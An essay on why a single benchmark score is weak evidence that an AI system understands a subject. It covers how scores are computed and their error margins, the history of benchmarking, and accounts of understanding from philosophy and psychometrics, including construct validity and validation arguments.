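# Why aggregate benchmark scores are weak evidence of understanding in AI systems, and what evidence should supplement them

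## How a benchmark score is produced and what is claimed from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly by a single score, the share of answers the rule counts as right. Readers often take a high score as a sign that a system understands the subject, as they might for a student with the same score. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on how testers produce it and exactly what someone claims from it.

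Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word, or part of a word, is, given the text so far. Today's models do this with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the predictions fit an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and further training gets the model to answer questions and follow instructions. To write an answer, the model picks a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

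### From one answer to one number

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a work in the philosophy of science, lists four components of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset with a portion reserved for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model must name the digit in each image, and the metric is the share it names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Benchmarks for language models follow the same pattern, except that the model is usually already trained and the tester supplies only the questions.

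Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Suppose an item asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere and offers four lettered choices, with nitrogen as B. The tester sends the question to the model. A grading program then looks for a letter in the reply, compares it with the answer key, and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Any reasoning the model wrote before the letter does not affect the result. For programming tasks, the grading program runs the model's code against a set of checks, which can be wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the checks rejected working code on many of the tasks that models often failed.

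The average of these ones and zeros is an aggregate score. A publisher may also average the scores from many benchmarks into a single aggregate score. MMLU, a widely cited test, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, according to Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. One answer therefore changes an MMLU score by about 0.007 percentage points.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the average in terms of mistakes. Let n be the number of items, xᵢ a question, yᵢ the answer in the key, and f(xᵢ) the model's answer. Let ℓ be 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Then

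empirical error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A model that gets 900 of 1,000 items right has an empirical error of 100/1,000, or 0.10, and an accuracy of 90%. That much is bookkeeping. What testers generally want is the expected error,

expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where E stands for the average over the whole population of questions from which the 1,000 came. Nobody can observe this quantity. The empirical error is a good estimate of it if the items are independent of the model (the developer did not train on them, for instance), if they are independent random draws from that one population, and if there are enough of them.

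*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the items as a random sample and reporting a standard error, which for right-or-wrong items is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For a model that gets 900 of 1,000 items right, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or 88.1% to 91.9%. With 90 right out of 100, it would be wider, from 84.1% to 95.9%. A second model that gets 915 of the 1,000 right scores 1.5 points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.5 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item instead, because the same items tend to be hard for different models and pairing removes that shared variation.

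The calculation also holds only if the items are unrelated, and often they aren't. Suppose the 1,000 questions come in 100 groups of ten, each group about one passage, and the model gets either all ten right or none. The test then contains only 100 independent observations, and the margin grows from 1.9 points to 5.9. Real data fall between this case and full independence. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups made the standard error about three times as large.

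If the model gives the same answers every time, its 90% on the 1,000 items is an exact count, and the 1.9-point margin applies only to the estimate of how it would do on other items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases its analysis on the distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of items, and "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

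### Where the practice came from

Shared test data go back to the early days of pattern recognition. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) starts its history with two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky. They had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One published method that had reported 78.4% accuracy at reading hand-printed characters scored 19.6% on the new cards.

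DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, institutionalised the practice in the 1980s. Before then, researchers mostly used demonstrations to justify the language programs that DARPA funded. A researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) describes the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." According to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 1969 letter by John Pierce of Bell Labs, which accused speech recognition of relying on "glamour" and "deceit", drove most American groups out of the field or into very limited problems. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new DARPA speech programme in which all groups shared training and test material and an automatic scoring method fixed in advance. Many researchers complained that it felt like a return to kindergarten, but newcomers could now join easily, and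 funders could see gradual progress even when no product was in sight.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different chronology, in which poor results on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, helped cause a long funding drought. Liberman, writing about speech and language research, puts the drought before the benchmark and decades of steady funding after it. His version fits the details of the programme better, though AI as a whole may have fared worse than speech research.

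In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, put datasets online for anyone to download, and machine learning researchers increasingly ranked methods on shared test data, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The most famous example was ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. Error rates there fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012 a neural network won by about 11 percentage points, which led the field to adopt the methods behind today's models. NIST has recently returned to an arrangement similar to its earlier evaluations for DARPA. It announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

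In the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress while accepting nearly every complaint against them. He describes the basic method as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking models on the test part. According to statistical theory, the test data should be kept locked away. Researchers instead put them on the internet and competed over them for years, which should have ruined them, yet methods that won on ImageNet went on to win elsewhere. Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another far better than scores do.

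*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays an argument by Koch and Peterson that competition over a few numbers favours whatever improves reliably with more data and computing power, and that this is partly why other lines of research declined after about 2014. Even if Hardt is entirely right, his defence covers benchmarks only as a way of choosing between methods. Researchers can use a benchmark to identify the better of two methods without knowing what a score of 90% means for the winner.

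### Four claims from one score

Suppose the 1,000 items are chemistry questions. People may then assert any of the following about the model that scored 90%, and they do not always notice when they pass from one to the next:

1. It answered 900 of these questions correctly.
2. It would answer about 90% of similar questions correctly.
3. It has a general ability in chemistry, which would show in problems of other kinds as well.
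4. It understands chemistry.

The averaging formula supports only two claims. The count of right answers follows by arithmetic, and the forecast about similar questions holds, within the margin of error, if the three conditions on the items are met. The expected error is an average over one population of questions. An average over textbook problems, for example, contains no information about laboratory planning. The formula also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answers. A model that works from chemical principles and a model that has picked up on wording typical of correct options have the same empirical error if they get equally many items right, and the same expected error if they would keep doing so on similar items. Inferring ability or understanding from the score requires further assumptions. Validity theory, which comes from psychological testing, is the study of such assumptions.

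*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers treat GLUE, a set of language tasks, and ImageNet as measures of general ability in language or vision, although both are finite and specific collections. A finite sample can support a general claim when it is drawn from a known population, as when a pollster picks 1,000 people from a register of voters. No comparable register exists of everything that counts as using language, so it is unclear what population a random sample of language tasks would come from.

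Benchmark names make it easier to move from a score to a claim about an ability. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation and MMLU for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, so the word "understanding" is already in the name when a score is reported, though the score is supposed to justify it. In 2024 *Nature* reported results from benchmarks with names such as "reading comprehension" under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

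The same step is easy to find in 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. The headline presents this score as Google's return to being "one of the top three labs in intelligence achieved". Yet Google's model averaged 62,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output per task, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 to reach the same score. A month later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Google's next model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as having "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". On leaderboards, "state of the art" means the best result so far, but here it describes abilities.

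### How quickly benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is useful for only a limited time, even for ranking models. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models have scores that are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

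Akhtar and colleagues' index divides the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). Values near 1 mean that the gap is small compared with the noise. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items. If the top five models on a 1,000-item test range from 90% down to 88%, the index is about 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With all 1,000 items counted, it drops to about 0.13, which counts as low. When they counted every item across their whole sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain, because it depends on how items are counted. Saturation may also have risen since the sample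 was collected, because it relies on developers' reports up to November 2025 and stronger models have appeared since.

If a benchmark properly tests a well-defined skill, saturation may mean that the top models have mastered that skill, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. The index cannot establish this because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark with five models clustered at 40% can therefore look as saturated as one with five clustered at 97%.

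## What would count as understanding

Someone who says a model understands chemistry is claiming more than its score shows, partly because people disagree about what understanding is. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use the word to mean at least four things, and a system can have one of them without the others.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a subject. The system might be a trained model on its own, the same model with web search, or the model together with the person prompting it. The subject might be English grammar or the meanings of English words. The answer may change if either the system or the subject changes.

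They imagine two programs that take a number of seconds and predict how far an object will have fallen. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measured times and distances. EQUATION calculates

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in performance will credit LOOK-UP with more of it. Someone who thinks performance is only evidence of understanding can prefer EQUATION, which contains the rule relating time to distance, while the table contains only its entries. These two people agree on every score, and running the same test again won't settle their disagreement.

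### Being able to do things with it

On an ability account, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it. Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use suggests that someone understands "bottle" if they use the word appropriately in different settings, whatever goes on in their head. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more demanding account of understanding why something is so. A person who understands can follow another's explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right conclusion when the facts change slightly. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, retells her example of someone who accepts from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. If the claim is true, they know why eating meat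 is wrong without understanding why.

Benchmarks measure performance, so this account suits them best, but a score is still only evidence of an ability. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely credit a model with understanding just the items on the test; they take the items as evidence of something wider, and how much wider is hard to say. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, its ability might cover falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. LOOK-UP fails when a tester asks about a time missing from its table, so an ability account can also rank EQUATION higher, provided the test includes new cases.

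A model can explain a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. In people, the abilities to explain a rule, apply it and spot mistakes usually come together, which is why a teacher can test one and assume the rest. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites a case in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then rhymed "out" with "soft" when completing an ABAB poem. When a tester asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Whether it understood the scheme depends on which of these abilities you require.

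### Grasping what depends on what

Grimm defends an older view, with roots in Aristotle, that we understand why something happened when we know its cause. The usual objection is an example from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down, and the fire chief tells a young boy that faulty wiring caused it. The boy now knows the cause from a reliable source, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He could correctly answer a multiple-choice question about the cause, but Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

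Grimm replies that there are two ways of knowing a cause. One is to accept a true sentence that states it, as you might accept a calculator's answer that 207 + 86 = 293. If the calculator also displayed that the sum is *necessarily* 293, you would only have another sentence to accept. The other, fuller way is to grasp how one thing depends on another, and therefore which changes would bring about other changes, much as you can see for yourself that the sum could not be anything else. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, ties this grasp to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?", which a tester can check.

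EQUATION calculates that an object falls about 19.6 metres in two seconds. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same object would fall about 3.2 metres. The formula gives this distance once someone replaces g, but EQUATION accepts only a number of seconds, so nobody can specify the Moon's gravity. It captures how distance depends on time and treats gravity as a fixed number.

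Chen and colleagues reasonably list what-if questions under abilities, since answering them is a performance. The ability and causal accounts differ over a student who has memorised the answers to every what-if question on the exam. A defender of the ability account has to ask further questions to show that the student doesn't understand, while a defender of the causal account can say straight away that the student lacks the necessary grasp. In practice, though, the second defender would need the same further questions to discover this.

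### Having the right things inside

The internal-representation account defines understanding by what a system contains. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says the system needs an adequate internal model of its subject that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" that couple the model to the subject, and reliable predictions as a result. In EQUATION, the internal model is the formula, and one bridge principle is that t stands for elapsed seconds. Freeborn thinks today's neural networks often meet these conditions but fall short of the scientific ideal, because their internal terms match the subject's parts poorly, they do not explicitly reduce the subject to more basic principles, and they unify it only weakly. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

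A system might represent a subject correctly but not use that representation. If brain scans showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but they kept misapplying it, we would still hesitate to say they understood it. Queloz and Beckmann address this by defining a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal machinery that mirrors the structure of the subject closely enough to get the task right. The machinery has to be present, the case has to activate it in the right way, and it has to control the answer.

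Understanding can be measured in two ways, whereas a benchmark gives only one score. *Depth* is how accurate and general a model's internal mechanisms are, and *hold* is how reliably they govern what the model does. Suppose one chemistry model always applies a crude rule that works on 70% of the items. Another has a fully general method, but cruder habits override it on 30% of the items and produce wrong answers. Both score 70%. The first model needs to learn more chemistry, whereas the second may only need more training in using what it has already learned. A developer can't tell from the score which problem a model has. Examining the model's internal mechanisms could in principle reveal this, but researchers can so far do so only partly.

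### Words connected to the world

The remaining account is mostly about language. Stevan Harnad called the underlying puzzle the symbol grounding problem. If words get their meaning only from other words, it is hard to see how they come to be about anything. He gave the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models. They take meaning to be the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. In their view, a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning because it is given only the words.

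*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes five senses of "grounding" from the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière and concentrates on two. Relational grounding concerns how words or internal states are connected to one another, as "coconut" is to "palm" and "milk". Referential grounding concerns whether they are connected to things in the world, such as actual coconuts. Text is full of relations between words, so the argument is mainly about referential grounding.

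One reply to Bender and Koller is that a word can refer to something its speaker has never encountered. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet the name refers to him because today's speakers belong to a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Language models learn from text that people in the chain wrote, so perhaps their words refer to him too. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from models' reliance on human text. It argues that a model's apparent grasp of meaning is inherited from human authors, whose words were already grounded, and so is not the model's achievement. But people inherit the name "Napoleon" as well, so the sceptic has to explain why inheritance is good enough for people and not for models. The obvious explanation is that people ground at least some of their words through their own senses, but this is a weaker objection to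 models that developers also train on images or connect to instruments.

If history does matter, no test of behaviour can establish some facts about understanding. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex. Conversations with a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in the same internal state. If we say it understands only the Alex it met, our reason must be its history, because its current behaviour and internal state would be the same either way.

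None of these four accounts is about consciousness, meaning subjective experience. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also separates "functional understanding", roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from both human-like understanding and consciousness.

### Three thought experiments

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that is LOOK-UP on an enormous scale. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length using only retrieval. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The same is true of understanding if understanding requires more than retrieval.

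Block's argument needs only that a machine that converses using a lookup table is conceivable. Nobody could build one. If a speaker had ten sensible choices for each word, a conversation of just 100 words could go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The best reply to Block is that any real machine that keeps up an open conversation must therefore use something far more compact than a table, so its good behaviour is evidence about how it works inside. Block may be right about what understanding is without giving us much reason to doubt that a real machine that converses well understands.

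For a fixed benchmark, however, Block's machine is easy to build. A list of the correct answer letters, one per question, would score 100% on MMLU. The compactness reply therefore works only to the extent that the questions are new to the model.

John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, replaces the table with a rulebook. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room while people outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following English instructions for manipulating the characters, he produces answers that a native speaker might have written, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely by running a program, because a program is also a set of rules for manipulating symbols.

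The example does show that a system can produce good answers even if the part doing the work doesn't understand them. Searle's conclusion also depends on the assumption that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the room does. The best-known objection to this assumption, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the question is whether the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain a second system, distinct from the one that speaks English. People's intuitions about this differ, and the example can't settle which are right.

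Queloz and Beckmann imagine a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next panel. No juror grasps the whole case, yet the notes may add up to a sound verdict. For Queloz and Beckmann, what matters is how the notes lead to the verdict. Searle's argument is meant to work whatever the rulebook contains, whether stored replies or something like EQUATION. On the internal-representation account, one would need to find out what the rulebook contains.

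Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is about learning. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the islanders talk about, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

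The story shows that a person can read meaning into replies from something that supplies none. Bender and Koller also use it to predict that a learner with access only to text will fail when someone needs practical help with a new situation. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. The octopus learned only from two people's chat, while a model's training text includes a great deal about bears, so the octopus may have failed because it had too little text rather than because it had only text.

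That reply does not refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. They can say that a model giving excellent advice still means nothing by it, because the model has no communicative intentions and its words have no link to bears. But then the quality of the advice is no longer evidence for or against their claim, and the dispute is again about whether an inherited link is enough for meaning.

### The dispute over language models

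By 2023 AI researchers were openly divided over whether language models understand text in any humanlike sense. That year Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described understanding as causal knowledge about concepts and the relations among them, where concepts are internal models of outside things and of oneself. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many people think this rules out language models because training on text teaches correlations, and knowledge of correlations may never become knowledge of causes.

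Keller and Eisenmann think it is too early to dismiss the possibility, and they attribute such dismissals to two mistakes. One is inferring simple processing from a simple training goal. Predicting the next word is a simple goal, but so are surviving and reproducing, and those goals led to the evolution of territorial defence and social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple goal *can* lead to complex processing. To judge whether it has done so in a given model, they rely on studies of model internals.

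The other mistake is to treat understanding as all or nothing, so that one striking failure proves its absence. In one test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." GPT-3.5 could work out that someone who saw only the label would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Ullman, who devised the transparent version, concluded that such models probably cannot represent what others believe. Later researchers found that many of the errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. This suggests that the model failed at least partly because it lacked a fact about bags. That is a reason not to read too much into failures, though a defender of the causal account might answer that knowing what transparency does is part of understanding the scene.

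Researchers broadly agree that understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026) observes in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* that a child who says the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round meets the standard of a classroom but not that of an astrophysics seminar. Chen and colleagues add that understanding may also come in several kinds, so a model could have one kind and lack another. Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models are "polyphonic", with many internal mechanisms of uneven quality contributing to each answer. A crude shortcut may be one part of a method that is sound as a whole, so finding one doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the sound mechanisms produced it.

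They also argue that nobody who relies on these systems can avoid the question. A doctor who gets a diagnosis for an unusual case from a model that scored 95% on a medical benchmark needs to know whether to trust *this* answer. Even if she avoids the word "understand" and asks only about pattern-matching, she must still distinguish patterns that track the causes of the disease from patterns in how people write about it, and people used the word "understanding" largely to make that distinction. I think they are right that she needs the distinction, but their argument is weaker support for calling it "understanding", because a sceptic can grant that some models track causes and still deny that they mean anything by what they write.

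Kempt and Lavie (2026) take a middle position in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They accept that "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for systems that recombine likely words without grasping them, suited earlier models, but argue that it no longer suits models that write out intermediate steps, check them and change course. In their view, these models reason by imitating people who think aloud, and can do so without fully understanding the concepts involved. They also think this reasoning is brittle because the models lack grounding and common sense.

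Better performance would not answer some current forms of scepticism. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models lack "normative standing", roughly the position of a participant who can be held to what they say, and that no change of architecture can supply it. If understanding requires such standing, neither a test nor an inspection of the model's internals could reveal it, because it depends on a system's place among people. The position is coherent, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between two models.

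Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no model fitted to past data can match human intelligence, because human life keeps producing situations from new populations. Their argument is about general intelligence rather than understanding, but it applies directly to benchmark scores, which predict results only for the population the items came from. The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because lacking a guarantee of success on new cases doesn't mean a model must fail on them. People also learn from the past and meet new situations without a guarantee.

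Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), now describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. The four accounts call for different methods:

| Account of understanding | Evidence that would count | What a high average score is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A set of abilities | Explaining, applying and answering what-if questions, including on new cases | Direct evidence, but only for the abilities and range of cases that the items cover |
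| A grasp of causes or structure | Answers that change when a relevant cause changes and stay the same when it does not | Little, unless the items ask what depends on what |
| The right internal representations | Internal structure that matches the subject and controls the answers | Indirect evidence, since different internals can produce the same score |
| Words connected to the world | A suitable history of contact with the things the words are about, through people, senses or action | Almost nothing by itself |

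## The assumptions between a score and a claim of understanding

Suppose again that a model has answered 90% of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly, and that someone concludes that it understands chemistry. The conclusion needs at least five further premises, which people rarely state:

1. *The items are a fair sample of chemistry problems.* They may instead be whatever was easy to collect. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a score on it is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.
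2. *The model did not see the items in training.* If the training data contained the questions or close copies of them (contamination), the model could have recalled the answers.
3. *The average represents the parts.* If exactly 100 of the questions are on reaction mechanisms, the model might have got all of those wrong and everything else right.
4. *Right answers come from the ability the items are meant to test.* A model may have a shortcut. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which programs that did nothing at all passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.
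5. *The test means for a machine what it means for a person.* The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) warns against reading a good score on medical exam questions as doctor-level expertise, since exams are a small part of a doctor's work. Examiners can assume that a human candidate has picked up much of the rest in training. Nobody can assume this of a model.

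If any of these premises is false, the score is weaker evidence of understanding, or none at all, though the model may still understand chemistry. Even if all five are true, the conclusion is unclear if the meaning of "understands" is unclear.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what developers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), a paper that researchers still use.

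An employer who hires workers using a block-stacking test can check the test by seeing whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. Tests of anxiety or intelligence are harder to check, because no single outcome settles how anxious or intelligent someone is, and nobody has a complete list of anxious behaviours to sample from. Anxiety and intelligence are constructs, properties that a test is meant to measure but that testers cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct.

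Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. Someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety also has to consider rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Other correlations help to decide between them. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. Psychologists call agreement with related measures convergent evidence and the lack of correlation with unrelated ones discriminant evidence.

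These expectations come from a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connects constructs with one another and with things people can observe. As the network grows, people can come to use it to correct the observations it started from. For example, people first judged temperature by touch, and valued thermometers because they roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more regular than touch, physicists explained why, and people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

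People with different theories of a trait can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about a test. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open attacks, a study that convinces the first that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the second that it doesn't. Likewise, people who disagree about what understanding is may disagree about whether a benchmark measures it, even when they have the same evidence.

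Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends this approach for language models. The main alternative is the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this demands too much for now, because studies of models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. He proposes that researchers draw up the network before writing the benchmark, starting from an established theory of human abilities in which reasoning has known relations to working memory, processing speed and other abilities. Researchers can also give the same model far more tests than a human volunteer would take.

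Abilities that go together in people may not go together in models, as Freiesleben accepts. When two tests that should correlate don't, either test may be wrong, or the theory that predicted the correlation may be. The theory is more suspect than usual if it was borrowed from human psychology.

### From a score to a conclusion, step by step

Even with a theory, a researcher has to decide what evidence to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to gather many kinds of evidence but gave much less guidance on which kinds a particular case needs. He proposed starting from the intended interpretation of a score and using its details to decide what evidence is needed. Kane (2013) developed this approach further in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Under it, researchers validate interpretations and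 uses of scores rather than tests themselves. For example, a model's chemistry score may be enough evidence to predict its results on similar exams but far too little to justify putting it in charge of a laboratory.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this approach to machine learning and summarise it in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. The symbol ∧ means "and", so in this formula the scores and the assumptions together imply the inference. Their procedure has four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions that would make it valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The researcher then repeats the steps with the narrower inference.

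They apply this to ImageNet, the photograph-labelling contest. A model's error rate on ImageNet is meant to reflect its error rate at classifying images in general. This requires the scores to carry over to new images of the same sort, to other image benchmarks, and to the task itself. When researchers rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same.

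The scoring rule can also favor less sensible answers. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, so the contest allowed five guesses per image and gave credit if the official label was among them. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks. Another model might guess two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign for a picture of a dog on a street, all of them plausible, and get no credit. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that models which rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher at classifying other images.

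A claim about a capability such as reasoning also requires a tested theory of the capability and items that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. A benchmark can fail by leaving out part of the construct or by letting something irrelevant affect the scores. Kane compared the argument from scores to such a claim to a bridge with several spans: if one span fails, the whole bridge can fall. Caban instead multiplies the losses. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity when someone generates the tasks, 20% when a program simulates the users and 25% when another program grades the results, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it is best treated as one because the losses may overlap, but it does show why several smaller losses can add up to a large one.

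### What benchmark developers do in practice

Bean and colleagues checked how often developers do any of this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, mostly covering 2018 to 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for words such as "benchmark" and "language model". That left 2,189 papers. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

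One main reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. To see how much the answers depended on the reviewer, the team had 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean two reviewers agreed on about 76% of papers. This level of agreement is good enough to show broad patterns, but differences of a few percentage points in the results mean little.

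Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, even though it was enough for developers to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell whether one model's lead over another is more than chance.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the property, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. These figures imply that about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition, 22% had none, and 41% had one that is widely agreed. When the Oxford Internet Institute announced the review, it said that around half the benchmarks tried to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. That is slightly imprecise,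 because a definition can be clear and still be contested.

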